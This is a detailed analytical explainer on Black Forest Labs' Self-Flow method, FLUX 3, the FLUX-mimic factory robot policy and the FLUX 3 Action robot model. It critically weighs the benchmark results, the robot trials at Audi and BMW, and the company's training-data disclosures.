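ImageNet is the hardest test for Self-Flow because DINOv2 was trained on ImageNet and 142 million web images chosen to resemble it. Self-Flow did better than REPA there only after about 3 million of the 4 million training steps, and REPA kept a better Inception Score, which rewards images that are varied and easy to recognise. In the text-to-image test, Self-Flow was ahead from early on and reached REPA's quality about 2.8 times faster. It also scored better when the team evaluated images with DINOv2's features, even though REPA trains a generator to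 match those features.

The teacher makes each training step slower. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a teacher that stops at 70% of its layers would add a little under a quarter to the computation in each step. If the factor of 2.8 is a reduction in steps, total computation would still fall by more than half.

Chefer and colleagues also trained text-to-image models of 290 million, 420 million, 625 million and 1 billion parameters. Self-Flow's lead over REPA grew with each increase in size, and its 625-million model outperformed REPA's 1-billion model. This result matters most for FLUX 3 because a company about to train a large model needs a method that doesn't only help small ones. But four models of up to 1 billion parameters are a limited basis for predicting how a far larger one would behave.

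Some of the other margins are small. Self-Flow leads SRA by 0.09 points on text to image, and the tables give one number per method, with no spread across repeated training runs. For audio, the team picked the best of 24 combinations of settings for Self-Flow and the best of six for plain flow matching, because only Self-Flow has a masking ratio to adjust. The extra attempts gave Self-Flow a better chance of a lucky result, although the team's plot of all the runs shows it ahead over a wide range of settings.

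Outside encoders remain useful even with Self-Flow. RAE, a design in which the generator works directly on an encoder's features instead of imitating them, scored 3.24 on ImageNet after a quarter as many steps. Adding Self-Flow lowered that to 2.95. The autoencoder in FLUX.2 was also produced by a procedure similar to REPA-E, a method related to REPA. The company has not said whether FLUX 3 uses the same autoencoder. If it does, features from an outside encoder may still influence the model indirectly.

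Better pictures don't prove better features, so the team tested the features separately. They froze the network after 2 million steps and trained a simple classifier to recognise ImageNet categories from its internal signals. The classifier did better on Self-Flow's early and middle layers than on those of a plain flow model. This is good evidence that Self-Flow captures more information about what is in a picture, but it doesn't show that the network can predict events, such as what happens when someone drops a cup.

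### Joint training on images, video and sound

In the experiments more relevant to FLUX 3, a single network learned images, video and audio. Chefer and colleagues gave each medium its own first and last layers and shared the layers in between. Each training batch contained only one medium, with images used 57% of the time, video 30% and audio 13%. The team then varied each medium's weight in the total loss.

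Self-Flow beat plain flow matching on every measure in all five settings, by 0.2% to 9.6%. The larger improvements were in images and video, and the smaller ones were mostly in audio. The runs also showed a trade-off between images and video. When the weighting favoured images, the Self-Flow model scored 2.74 on images and 96.7 on video (lower is better). When it favoured video, the image score worsened to 3.19 and the video score improved to 58.0. A 625-million-parameter network evidently has too little capacity to handle every medium well, and the trade-off may be smaller in a larger one.

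None of this tests Black Forest Labs' main argument for FLUX 3, that a network learns more from images, video and sound together than separately, but a further experiment comes closer. The team trained models to continue a still image as a video with sound, starting either from a network trained on all three media or from one trained only on video. With the same amount of video training, starting from the multimodal network gave better video. But that network had also seen millions of extra images and already had working layers for sound, whereas the video-only network had to learn those layers from scratch. The extra data could explain the result even if the network gained nothing from learning how the media relate, such as how an impact relates to its noise. The training method mattered more, since a video-only start with Self-Flow beat a multimodal start with plain flow matching.

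The largest model in the paper had 4 billion parameters and trained for just 100,000 steps on high-resolution images and videos. The lettering in its samples is cleaner than in those from a plain flow model of the same kind.

### The robot test

In its post on the mimic partnership, Black Forest Labs distinguishes between how well a network models the world and how easily another system can extract that knowledge from the network's features. A network might render a sliding box perfectly but encode the relevant information in a form that a robot controller can't use. The company argues that Self-Flow improves both.

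Chefer and colleagues tested this with simulated robots. They fine-tuned two of the jointly trained 625-million-parameter networks, one from Self-Flow and one from plain flow matching, on 73,500 recorded robot episodes from the RT-1 dataset. Given an instruction and a camera image, each model predicted 49 video frames and six robot commands of seven numbers each. The simulator carried out all six commands, then returned a new image for the next prediction.

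Self-Flow had a higher average success rate than the plain flow model throughout fine-tuning. After 30,000 steps, Self-Flow had some success in every group of tasks, while the plain flow model failed every attempt to open a drawer and put something inside. After 100,000 steps, the two were about equal at picking up a can and at opening or closing a drawer, but Self-Flow was still clearly better at placing one object near another and at carrying out two actions in a row.

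The team reads this as a sign of better visual reasoning, which fits the results, since Self-Flow kept its lead specifically where a robot has to relate several things. However, the team ran each checkpoint through the drawer-and-object task's seven attempts twice, so each method's score rests on only 14 attempts, and one success changes it by about seven percentage points. Both networks had also learned from video, so the experiment supports Self-Flow over plain flow matching but doesn't show whether video training prepares robots better than training on images and text.

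Black Forest Labs later wrote that Self-Flow had reached a given success rate in half the training steps, and concluded that a new task needs less data. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because both models had all 73,500 episodes available. Halving the training steps saves computing time, but the expensive part of robot learning is recording the episodes. To support the claim, the team would have had to repeat the comparison with fewer episodes.

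### From Self-Flow to FLUX 3

Black Forest Labs calls FLUX 3 "the scaled-up version of Self-Flow". The company trained it from the beginning on images, video and audio, using tens of millions of hours of general video. It added hundreds of thousands of hours of video showing people or robots handling objects, which would be on the order of 1% of the total.

Further figures come from Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a form that the European Union's AI Act requires. The form gives sizes only in broad ranges.

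| Data | Self-Flow's joint experiments | FLUX 3, according to the EU form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 200 million | more than 1 billion |
| Video | 6 million clips | more than 1 million hours |
| Separate audio | about 2,800 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours |
| Text | captions | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, mainly captions |

Video accounts for nearly all of the training compute, and audio makes up less than 0.5% of the tokens in a 720p video with sound. This is because video needs far more tokens than images or audio. In the Self-Flow paper, a small image took 256 tokens, while a very low-resolution (192p) clip of about two seconds took around 3,000, plus 48 for its soundtrack. A 720p frame has about 14 times as many pixels, so the same clip at that resolution would need about 42,000 video tokens. The soundtrack would still need only 48, or 0.1% of the total. FLUX 3 may compress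 its data differently, but any similar scheme would give similar proportions.

Black Forest Labs argues from these shares that a model has "no choice but to learn contact, motion, weight, cause and effect" to generate realistic video, and that sound and robot commands are then easy to add. But the compute share doesn't show what the network learned, and a large part of those 42,000 tokens describes walls, clothing and light.

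### Adding actions

Black Forest Labs' best evidence for one shared network is how quickly video quality recovered after the company added action prediction to a large training run. It reports that human ratings of videos generated from text and from a starting image fell by up to 10% and were back at their old level after 3,500 steps. The company's explanation is that the network already had a model of the world and only had to learn how commands relate to it.

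Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, but here the damage to video was temporary. A business that wants to sell both video and robot models might therefore be able to use one expensive pretraining run for both.

It is less clear that adding the actions did no harm. The natural comparison is with a copy of the model trained for the same 3,500 steps on video alone, but the company reports no such run. If that copy had improved by 3%, for example, the model trained with actions would be 3% behind, because it only returned to its starting point. The company also hasn't said how many raters took part, how much robot data it added or what batch size it used, so 3,500 steps could be a little training or a lot.

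The recovery is also weak evidence for a shared understanding of physics, because robot commands are so small. The Self-Flow robot test used 42 numbers for the commands alongside 49 frames of video. A large network could probably fit them in with little effect on the rest of what it does, even without using anything it had learned about weight and contact. Repeating the run with robot videos paired with the wrong commands could test this. If video quality recovered just as fast, that would suggest only that the network had spare capacity.

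The post includes no measure of how good the predicted actions from this run were. A model can produce smooth, plausible commands that miss the object by two centimetres, so the commands have to be tested on robots. Black Forest Labs has pursued two ways of building models that predict actions. According to its launch post, one is to train FLUX 3 itself to predict them, and the other is to fine-tune specialised action models from the video network. FLUX-mimic, the model that controls the robots at Audi, uses the second approach.

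### What remains undisclosed

Neither July post gives a parameter count for FLUX 3, and the known sizes of Image Klein and FLUX 3 Action don't reveal the full model's size. Black Forest Labs says it used NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 systems for Image Klein, but not how many or for how long. The posts also omit the masking ratios and loss weights of the final FLUX 3 run, so an outsider could reproduce the Self-Flow experiments but not FLUX 3.

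At the launch, Black Forest Labs promised to release more technical details. Its September report on FLUX 3 Action covers the company's robot model from pretraining to fine-tuning, but no equivalent report for the full video, image and audio model had appeared by early December.

The largest gap is in the sources of the data. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), last revised in June, still described the training mix of the FLUX family as text and images. The EU form for FLUX 3 gives more detail, listing licensed collections, private datasets from other suppliers, public datasets, and prompts and images from API customers who had not opted out. The one public dataset it names is Egocentric-100K, first-person video from the company Build AI, which would suit a model meant to learn how hands handle objects.

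According to the form, neither Black Forest Labs nor anyone acting for it used crawlers, which are programs that automatically collect material from websites. That answer doesn't cover how its suppliers got their data. The suppliers' names are confidential, and the form's only statement about respecting rightsholders' wishes is that the suppliers "implement a variety of measures to comply with applicable laws".

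Black Forest Labs reports in the form that it trained FLUX 3 partly on synthetic images and videos from its own models. FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 can't make video, so the synthetic clips presumably came from unreleased models. If objects in those clips moved wrongly, FLUX 3 may have learned the mistakes. The company doesn't report what share of the training data the clips made up. It also describes the data as suited to action prediction, but gives amounts only for text, images, audio and video, not for recorded actions.

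*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that such summaries are legally meant to be detailed enough for people to exercise their rights, for instance over copyright and personal data. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, graded the Black Forest Labs summary on 4 August 2026, giving it a B for transparency (76%) and a C for usefulness (59%). The lab took off most points for completeness in the sections on data processing, private datasets and user data.

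These grades measure how well the form serves rightsholders. Researchers can't use the form to search the training videos for near-copies of a test scene, so outside tests of physical understanding have to use scenes unlike anything the model is likely to have seen.

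## FLUX-mimic: factory robots built on FLUX 3

mimic robotics built FLUX-mimic, a robot policy, on the video network of FLUX 3. The company grew out of ETH Zurich's Soft Robotics Lab in 2024 and makes dexterous hands for conventional robot arms (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?*, 2026). The company calls FLUX-mimic a video-action model, a policy that reads its actions from the features of a video generator. It first tried this approach on a generator from NVIDIA.

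### mimic-video

The main weakness of vision-language-action models (VLAs) is that they learn physics only from robot demonstrations, which are scarce because a person has to steer the robot through each one. *mimic-video* (Pai, Achenbach et al., 2025) proposed getting the knowledge of motion from a video generator instead. The demonstrations would then only have to teach the robot how to turn an expected motion into motor commands.

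To see how hard it is to translate video into robot commands, the team trained a small action decoder on a video model's features. They tested it with the model's own prediction of what would happen next and with a real recording of an expert completing the task. With the real recording, the robot succeeded almost every time, even if the video model had never trained on footage of that robot. It did worse with predicted video, though fine-tuning the video model on robot footage helped. Translating a correct prediction into commands is therefore fairly easy, and the quality of the prediction limits the robot.

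The full system used Cosmos-Predict2, an open NVIDIA video model with 2 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it on robot video, froze it, and trained a 500-million-parameter decoder on the features from its 19th layer.

A robot can't wait for a finished video before each movement, so the team varied how much noise the video model removed before the decoder used its features. The best average result on a simulated benchmark came from a single pass over pure noise. Pai and colleagues give two reasons. First, the decoder was trained on features from real recordings, which lack the small errors found in generated video, and leaving noise in the picture hides those errors. Second, little changes late in denoising, so the network's layers mostly copy their input and carry less information about the motion.

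Another test supports the second explanation. When the team used real future video, which has no generation errors, the decoder was most accurate at a noise level of about 0.4 and became much less accurate as the noise approached zero. The best level also depends on the task. Choosing it separately for each of the four tasks raised the average success rate on the benchmark from 46.9% to 56.3%.

The paper's best-known result is that mimic-video needed only 10% of the recorded actions to match the best score of a comparable VLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. With a single demonstration per task, it succeeded 77% of the time. The team also tested real robots with two arms and dexterous hands, making 54 attempts at each of two tasks. mimic-video packed a measuring tape in 72.2% of attempts and moved a package to a conveyor belt in 92.6%. The best competing policy scored 42.6% and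 74.1%, although it had extra cameras on the robot's wrists and mimic-video had only one fixed camera.

The VLA in these tests was a model the team built in the style of π0.5. It lacked π0.5's extensive training on other robots, so that it would differ from mimic-video mainly in its backbone. The experiment is therefore a good test of video against image-and-text pretraining, but it gives little evidence of how mimic-video would compare with π0.5 itself. Mimic-video also needs more computation, although it needs less data. On LIBERO, each of its training updates took 3.8 quadrillion operations, about 70 times the VLA's 55 trillion. Pai and colleagues consider this worthwhile because computing power is easier to obtain than expert demonstrations.

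### How FLUX-mimic turns video features into movement

mimic-video needed 1.3 seconds on a consumer graphics card to compute three seconds of motion. FLUX-mimic replaces the NVIDIA backbone and works in shorter steps. Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, describe the following cycle:

1. The video backbone, which starts from FLUX 3's weights, receives five past frames, spaced a fifth of a second apart, and a written instruction such as "Clip the black cable into the three white clips on the black panel."
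2. The backbone runs one denoising step on the frames to come. This produces features in every layer but no finished video.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, receives the robot's current state and a chunk of 20 commands that consists of noise. It has as many layers as the backbone, and each one attends to the matching backbone layer, which means that it picks out the features most relevant to the commands.
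4. The action expert removes the noise from the chunk. The 20 commands cover about 1.3 seconds of motion.
5. The robot carries out the first eight commands, about half a second's worth, and the cycle repeats with new frames.

Discarding the other twelve commands lets the robot correct itself. If a foam part slips, the next chunk starts from frames that show the slip.

The connection between all the layers is new, since mimic-video's decoder read only one. The robots also have three cameras, one fixed and two on the wrists. The largest change is in training: mimic-video froze its backbone while the decoder learned, whereas FLUX-mimic trains both networks together on the sum of two errors:

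L_policy = L_action + λ_video · L_video

Each term is the flow-matching error from earlier, the squared difference between the predicted velocity and the true one. L_action measures it for the robot's commands and L_video for the future frames. The weight λ_video is 1 in the main experiments. If the action error is 0.2 and the video error is 0.5, the total is 0.7. A change that cuts the action error to 0.1 but raises the video error to 0.7 would increase the total to 0.8, so training discourages it. The video term therefore keeps the backbone able to predict video while it adapts to the robot.

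For each training example, the team draws the noise levels for video and actions independently, favouring high levels for both. For actions, about 65% of the draws are more than half noise. Video inputs are also often close to pure noise, which suits a backbone that has to supply useful features at the start of denoising.

Speed is the obvious reason for not rendering the video. According to Black Forest Labs, a pass through the optimised backbone takes less than 80 milliseconds on one RTX 5090 graphics card. At 80 milliseconds each, 50 denoising steps would take four seconds, three times as long as the motion in the chunk. The company says the complete system reacts in 101 milliseconds when it uses one step. The robot also computes its next chunk while carrying out the current one, so it doesn't pause between them.

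All About Industries' *ETH Spin-Off Brings AI-Assisted Fine Motor Skills to Audi Production* adds that the system runs entirely on site, so a lost internet connection won't stop the robot.

### What happened at Audi

Public accounts differ on how far the work at Audi has gone. In Black Forest Labs' July post, Christoph Schneider of the Audi Production Lab says that the carmaker "has been testing and deploying FLUX-mimic" and that the robots have solved complex work with soft parts. The post lists the factory jobs for which mimic has used the model:

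- kitting, which means sorting parts into trays
- inserting electronic control units into tight fixtures
- assembling components
- handling seals and cables

The post doesn't specify which of these jobs the robots did at Audi. The investment firm Air Street, which has a stake in Black Forest Labs, says they did all of them at the Production Lab and describes a robot there that inserts a control unit and tries again when it misses a grasp. A machine-translated article in All About Industries, based on a press release, goes further and reports that the technology is "already in use" at Audi. It includes a photograph of a robot working on car doors.

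According to Metrology News' *Eliminating Risks Before Introducing New Technologies Into Smart Manufacturing Operations*, the Production Lab is a test site in Gaimersheim, a few minutes from Audi's main plant in Ingolstadt, and its staff find out whether new technology is suitable for series production. In an interview that Audi (2026) published, the lab's head, Henning Löser, says his team creates "laboratory conditions in the real world". A robot there may handle real parts without any cars that Audi sells depending on its work.

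mimic's own wording in July also suggests a trial. Its co-founder Stephan-Daniel Gravert said that the company wanted to use the partnership with Audi to prove the model on real production lines, according to Robotics 24/7's *mimic robotics introduces FLUX-mimic, bringing frontier Video-Action Models to Audi factory floor* (2026). The proof was evidently still to come.

RoboHorizon's *Audi Deploys AI-Powered Robotic Hands on Its Production Line* (2026) reported in February that a two-armed mimic robot was going onto Audi's lines to install sealing strips. If that is accurate, mimic's robots reached the line before FLUX-mimic existed, and "deploying" could mean that Audi has been installing the new model on robots already there. But RoboHorizon is a weak source, and neither Audi nor mimic has published how many robots there are, how fast they work or how often people have to help them.

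On the available evidence, Audi has tested FLUX-mimic on real production tasks and may have used it on a line, but its use in regular production is unproven. Good test scores alone would not make it ready for that. A robot that handles one part per minute and succeeds 95% of the time would fail 24 times in an eight-hour shift, and each failure could require a worker to step in.

### The July claims

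The 95% figure comes from mimic's July benchmark, in which a preview of FLUX-mimic sorted soft parts on a real robot. Air Street reports 55% for a version of π0.5 adapted with the same data and 70% for a flow-matching policy trained specifically for the task. Each score appears to be based on 20 attempts, so 95% would be 19 successes.

All About Industries writes that FLUX-mimic achieved this "out of the box". Air Street says more specifically that mimic did no further training on that one task after training the model on its mixture of robot data. That mixture could well have included the same task, so "out of the box" doesn't necessarily mean the model had never been trained on it.

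The July result most relevant to what a video generator learns came from a test in which mimic froze the video-trained FLUX backbone and trained only the action decoder. Black Forest Labs reports that this version still outperformed earlier VLAs, while Air Street says only that it "remained competitive". π0.5 failed every attempt under the same restriction. The FLUX features must therefore have contained useful information about handling objects before any training on robot commands. The comparison doesn't show that this information came from learning about motion, because the two backbones differ in many other ways, including the footage of factory work in FLUX 3's training.

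Black Forest Labs also points to robots that miss a grasp and try again. It argues that nobody can demonstrate every failure, so this ability has to come from the model's knowledge of the world. But people who steer robots also miss grasps, and the company doesn't report whether mimic removed those misses from the demonstrations. If the misses stayed in, the robot may have learned to recover by imitating people.

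mimic's boldest July claim was about data. Depending on the difficulty of the task, the company said, FLUX-mimic could learn a new job from as little as 30 minutes of robot data, where earlier approaches needed 30 hours or more. Robotics 24/7 repeats the claim without naming a task or a success rate. Four months later, mimic published an experiment that allows a partial check.

### The BMW study

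Chisari and colleagues released their paper on 11 November 2026. Four of them work at BMW and the rest at mimic. They identified about 40 jobs that people do by hand in car factories, selected those feasible for their robots, and recorded 295.8 hours of work on 31 tasks.

Operators steered robots for 218.9 hours of the recordings, which capture both video and commands. For the other 76.8 hours, people did the work themselves with cameras on their wrists and torso. That footage contains no robot commands, so the team could use it only to train the video backbone. It covers 11 tasks that nobody demonstrated on a robot.

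The team ran the main tests on Franka arms with dexterous hands. It compared FLUX-mimic with π0.5, which it fine-tuned on the test tasks, and with a smaller flow-matching policy that it trained separately for each task. The table shows completed tasks out of total attempts.

| Task | Flow-matching policy | π0.5 | FLUX-mimic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mount a control unit on a bracket | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
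| Insert a control unit into a fixture | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Sort foam covers into slots | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Route a cable along a door panel | 10 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Average success rate | 52.6% | 27.6% | 82.8% |

Across all tasks, FLUX-mimic succeeded in 65 of 78 attempts and the flow-matching policy in 41, a lead that is unlikely to be due to chance. The scores on individual tasks are much less certain. A score of 17 out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%, and even 20 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate of about 83%. On the cable task, FLUX-mimic and the flow-matching policy differed by only one success. This is the least favourable result for the idea that video training teaches a robot how flexible things move, because a cable changes shape throughout the task.

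π0.5 was a weak opponent here. It lost on average to a much simpler policy with no previous robot training, and Chisari and colleagues suggest a reason. Physical Intelligence had trained π0.5 mainly on robots with two-finger grippers, and the team had to add a new output layer for the hands. π0.5's published training mix also contains no industrial tasks. On the bracket task, it placed the metal piece and picked up the control unit, but never mounted the unit precisely enough.

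π0.5 matched FLUX-mimic's average success rate when the robots used grippers instead of dexterous hands. The team repeated the two control-unit tasks on Trossen arms, which have two-finger grippers, and trained new versions of both models for them. FLUX-mimic completed 10 of 20 bracket attempts and 14 of 20 fixture attempts, while π0.5 completed 12 of 20 on each task, so both averaged 60%. With the dexterous hands, FLUX-mimic had averaged 85% on the same two tasks and π0.5 had averaged 15%.

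FLUX-mimic's lead of 70 percentage points disappeared on a different robot. If the lead had come mainly from what its backbone had learned about the parts and how they fit together, some of it should have survived, since the tasks were the same. The grippers may be worse suited to the work, which would hold back any policy, and the two setups were at different sites. But the tie suggests that experience with a particular type of hand can matter as much as video pretraining.

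The conditions were also favourable to every policy. The robots worked in a dedicated cell with uniform lighting and background, and the team started the parts in five or six preset arrangements per task, varying their position and orientation. These controls make the comparison repeatable, but a factory would have changing light, worn parts and people walking past.

### How much demonstration data FLUX-mimic saves

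For the foam covers, the team trained each policy on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours of demonstrations and tested every version 40 times. With one hour of demonstrations, FLUX-mimic succeeded in 45% of attempts, the flow-matching policy in 7.5% and π0.5 in 2.5%. FLUX-mimic reached 77.5% with two hours and 95% with eight. With all 32 hours, FLUX-mimic scored 92.5%, the flow-matching policy 70% and π0.5 82.5%.

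On this task, FLUX-mimic did better with two hours of data than the flow-matching policy did with 32, so it needed at most one-sixteenth as much. It beat π0.5's best score with a quarter of the data. At 32 hours, it led π0.5 by 37 successes to 33, a difference that could easily be chance. Its advantage is therefore mainly that it needs less data, and a company willing to record 32 hours might get similar results from either model.

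The results don't confirm the July figure of 30 minutes. The team didn't test an amount that small, and with one hour the robot still failed more often than it succeeded. An easier task might need less, which mimic's wording allowed for.

A more serious problem is that the team included its entire industrial collection in the backbone's video pretraining, including all the recordings of the test tasks. The policy with one hour of demonstrations therefore relied on a network that had also trained on video of the other 31 hours, with the same robot and foam covers. Neither rival had that advantage. The experiment measures how many recorded commands FLUX-mimic needs once it has plenty of video of the task, not how much data it needs for a new job.

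The distinction affects the cost. When an operator steers a robot, the system records the video and the commands together, so a factory that already has 32 hours of such video also has the matching commands and has saved nothing. It would save money if the video came from a cheaper source, such as workers wearing cameras while they do their normal jobs. mimic collected such footage, but the paper doesn't test how well a robot learns a task when all the earlier video shows people.

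### Training with and without video prediction

The team also trained a version of FLUX-mimic with λ_video set to 0, so that only errors in the commands counted. Both versions started from the same pretrained backbone, used the full dataset and updated the backbone's weights during training. The version that also predicted video sorted the foam covers in 20 of 20 attempts, and the other in 13 of 20. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time.

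Without the video term, FLUX-mimic scored 65%, slightly below the flow-matching policy's 70% and π0.5's 75% in the main test. Starting from a large video generator gave FLUX-mimic an advantage on this task only when it also kept predicting video while it learned to act.

Predicting the next frames may teach the network something useful about the task. Alternatively, the video term may mainly preserve what the backbone had already learned, which training on commands alone may overwrite. Freezing the backbone would also preserve that learning, and mimic's July results with a frozen network suggest that this can work. Testing a frozen version under the November conditions would show how much of the gain comes from preservation alone. Both versions would also need several training runs, since the paper reports one score for each and results can vary with the random starting point.

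Chisari and colleagues cite a related finding from Fast-WAM, another robot policy that learns to predict video but skips the prediction when it acts. Removing video from its training lowered its performance more than skipping video generation during use. This makes it less likely that the result with the foam covers was peculiar to one task.

### A test on a new task

MoveTheNeedle.news concludes that how much practice FLUX-mimic would need for a job it had never seen "remains an open question". To answer it, mimic would have to keep the new task out of both the video pretraining and the demonstrations. Ideally, someone else would choose the task after mimic had fixed the backbone's weights, and the task would involve parts that appear nowhere in the 295.8 hours.

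A fair comparison would give the competing policies the same opportunities. π0.5 could train on all 218.9 hours of robot demonstrations first, and both models could then learn the new task on a robot whose hands they had trained on equally. A second FLUX backbone, trained without the industrial footage, would show how much general video contributes. A third of the same size, trained on still images from the same sources, would show whether motion matters.

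Each policy would also need more attempts, because reliably telling a success rate of 85% from one of 95% takes about 140, compared with the 18 to 40 in the November study. Some attempts should take place under changing light and with parts in unplanned positions, and the learning curve should include the 30 minutes that mimic advertised.

The people who built FLUX-mimic also ran its published tests. An outside evaluator who didn't know which policy was controlling the robot would avoid unintended favouritism, such as setting out the parts more carefully for one policy than for another. Le Fil IA reports that Positronic Robotics ran such a blind test on a real arm for Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Action.

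## FLUX 3 Action: an open-weight model for robot control

mimic robotics and Black Forest Labs created FLUX-mimic together for mimic's own robots. In September 2026, Black Forest Labs released a robot model for everyone else: FLUX 3 Action, a world action model with 7 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download and adapt to a particular machine. Outsiders can run it alongside its rivals, and NVIDIA, whose own robot models compete with it, keeps a public ranking of results in simulation.

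### Inputs, outputs and training

FLUX 3 Action receives images from the robot's cameras, the robot's current state and a written instruction. It predicts an action chunk covering the next 2.13 seconds and the video that the cameras should record in that time. One network removes the noise from both at once, so the frames and the commands can influence each other. If the unfinished video shows the gripper closing on a mug's handle, the unfinished commands should move the gripper to the handle. FLUX-mimic's action expert, by contrast, reads features from an unfinished video that the system then discards.

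Black Forest Labs argues that joint prediction lets a model apply what it learned from video to robot control, with only a limited amount of recorded action. Joint prediction takes more computing time, because frames take up far more tokens than commands. Some developers save time by restricting the exchange between video and actions. The company objects that this fundamentally changes what the model is and can do, and has instead tried to reduce the computing time that full joint prediction needs.

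Le Fil IA describes the three stages of training in a machine-written summary of an article from the technology site MarkTechPost. The summary's figures match the company's report where the two overlap, which makes its other figures more credible.

The first stage is FLUX 3's pretraining on video, images and audio. The second, called midtraining, introduces actions by mixing some of the pretraining data with video paired with a record of what the person or machine was doing. The paired video shows video games, human hands, handheld grippers and 14 types of remotely steered robots. Most of it uses one format, EE50, which describes an action with 50 numbers. "EE" probably stands for end effector, the hand or gripper at the end of an arm. If the format describes an action by where the hand goes, that would explain how people and robots can share it even though their joints have little in common.

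Such data is easy to collect from games, because a computer can log every key press along with the picture. Black Forest Labs also uses games to test navigation, as a step toward agents that operate computers or do other tasks that require quick reactions.

The third stage, fine-tuning, fits the model to one robot and its commands. For the simulated tests, that robot is a Franka arm, and each command has eight numbers: seven joint positions and one that opens or closes the gripper. The recordings come from DROID, a large public collection made with real Franka arms.

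Pretraining made a large difference. According to Le Fil IA, a network trained on DROID alone succeeded in less than 1% of attempts at the simulated tasks, while one that started from the pretrained backbone succeeded in 11.6%. The finished model succeeds in about 42%. Le Fil IA's wording suggests that the 11.6% version skipped midtraining, the stage that connects video with actions. If so, most of the final score depends on that stage.

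The network without pretraining was also a weak baseline, because it had to learn what a bowl looks like from robot recordings. The comparison therefore supports pretraining in general rather than pretraining on video in particular.

### RoboLab-120

The simulated tasks come from RoboLab-120, a benchmark designed mostly at NVIDIA and described in *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli et al., 2026). It has 120 tabletop pick-and-place tasks, such as putting an apple and an orange on a plate and then a banana in a bowl. A simulated Franka arm with a two-finger gripper performs them, using one camera on its wrist and another beside the table. Yang and colleagues gave each policy ten attempts per task, or 1,200 in all. Most entries in the public ranking also made ten attempts per task, but two of the current leaders, AMP1 and Lakeside, made 25, or 3,000 in all.

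Older benchmarks such as LIBERO use nearly the same scenes for training and testing, so a policy can score well by memorising them. The policies that Yang and colleagues tested had learned only from real DROID recordings, and they met the simulated tasks for the first time in the test. The tasks cover three kinds of skill, and many involve more than one:

- visual: picking the right object by its colour, type or size
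- relational: counting, following "and" and "or", and understanding positions
- procedural: stacking objects, turning them over or using them in the right way

FLUX 3 Action ranked first on its release, succeeding in 515 of 1,200 attempts (42.92%). OASIS WAM, a closed system that adds a vision-language model to a world action model, followed with 39.0%, and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano scored 36.8%. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scored 28.0%. A selection from NVIDIA's leaderboard shows that five newer systems had passed all four by 5 December.

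| Rank | Policy | Type | Success | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% | not listed |
| 2 | SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | 57.1% | not listed |
| 3 | Lakeside | "LWM" | 51.0% | 5 billion |
| 4 | BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% | 8 billion |
| 5 | Praxis-1 (Runway) | WAM | 46.2% | 27.3 billion |
| 6 (tie) | FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 42.9% | 7 billion |
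| 6 (tie) | Cosmic | Motion planner with pretrained models | 42.3% | about 350 million |
| 7 (tie) | OASIS WAM | WAM with vision-language model | 39.0% | 16 billion plus the language model |
| 8 | Cosmos 3 Nano | WAM | 36.8% | 16 billion |
| 11 (tie) | π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 3.3 billion |

NVIDIA warns that most published benchmarks use too few attempts to tell two policies apart. With 1,200 attempts, chance alone can move a score of 43% by about 2.8 points in either direction. FLUX 3 Action's 6-point lead over Cosmos 3 Nano is too large to attribute to chance, but its 4-point lead over OASIS WAM is borderline.

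For its own report, Black Forest Labs measured a version of the model more precisely, at 42.2% ± 0.36. The ± figure is one standard error, so the 95% range is about twice as wide. On the simplest calculation, achieving an error that small would take around 19,000 attempts, or nearly 16 full runs of the benchmark. The leaderboard's 42.92% differs from this result by half of the leaderboard figure's standard error, so the two are consistent.

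The leaderboard breaks the scores down by skill. FLUX 3 Action and Cosmos 3 Nano were nearly equal on relational tasks, with 208 and 207 successes in 420 attempts. FLUX 3 Action did better on visual tasks, with 299 successes to 219 in 840 attempts, and on procedural tasks, with 79 to 60 in 220. The visual lead is solid, but those tasks test object recognition, which an image generator also has to do. Procedural tasks depend more on how things move, and the lead on them is only just larger than chance would normally produce.

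Two of the newer entries make it harder to credit video prediction for a high score. BiMind v0.5 is a vision-language-action model, the type that predicts only actions, and it beats every entry the leaderboard labels a WAM. It also scores higher than FLUX 3 Action on procedural tasks, 43.6% to 35.9%. Cosmic combines conventional motion-planning software with pretrained models. It ties with FLUX 3 Action despite having one-twentieth as many parameters, though it has the advantage of also receiving depth measurements. These systems differ in too many ways for a fair test of any one design, but they show that a policy can reach this level without generating video.

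How well RoboLab predicts real performance is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues compared it with RoboArena, a benchmark that uses physical robots, and found that the four policies scored on both ranked in the same order. With only four policies, there is a 1 in 24 chance of that happening at random, and none of the four was a world action model. RoboLab's simulated objects are also rigid, so it doesn't test policies on anything like the cables and foam parts that FLUX-mimic handles.

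FLUX 3 Action generates video as well as actions, but a success rate measures only the actions. Anyone with the weights could compare the predicted frames with what the cameras record afterwards, especially in failed attempts. If the predicted video shows a firm grip on the banana each time the real gripper misses it, the model is generating the outcome described in the instruction rather than the outcome of its own commands. This comparison would be a better test than the leaderboard of whether the model predicts how the world responds to actions.

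### Two kinds of distillation

Black Forest Labs offers the model in a base version, a version with guidance distillation, and a version with guidance distillation that needs only one denoising step.

Guidance makes a generator follow its instructions more closely. In its usual form, the network runs twice at each denoising step, once with the instruction and once without it. If u is the velocity it predicts without the instruction and c the velocity with it, the generator uses

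u + w · (c − u)

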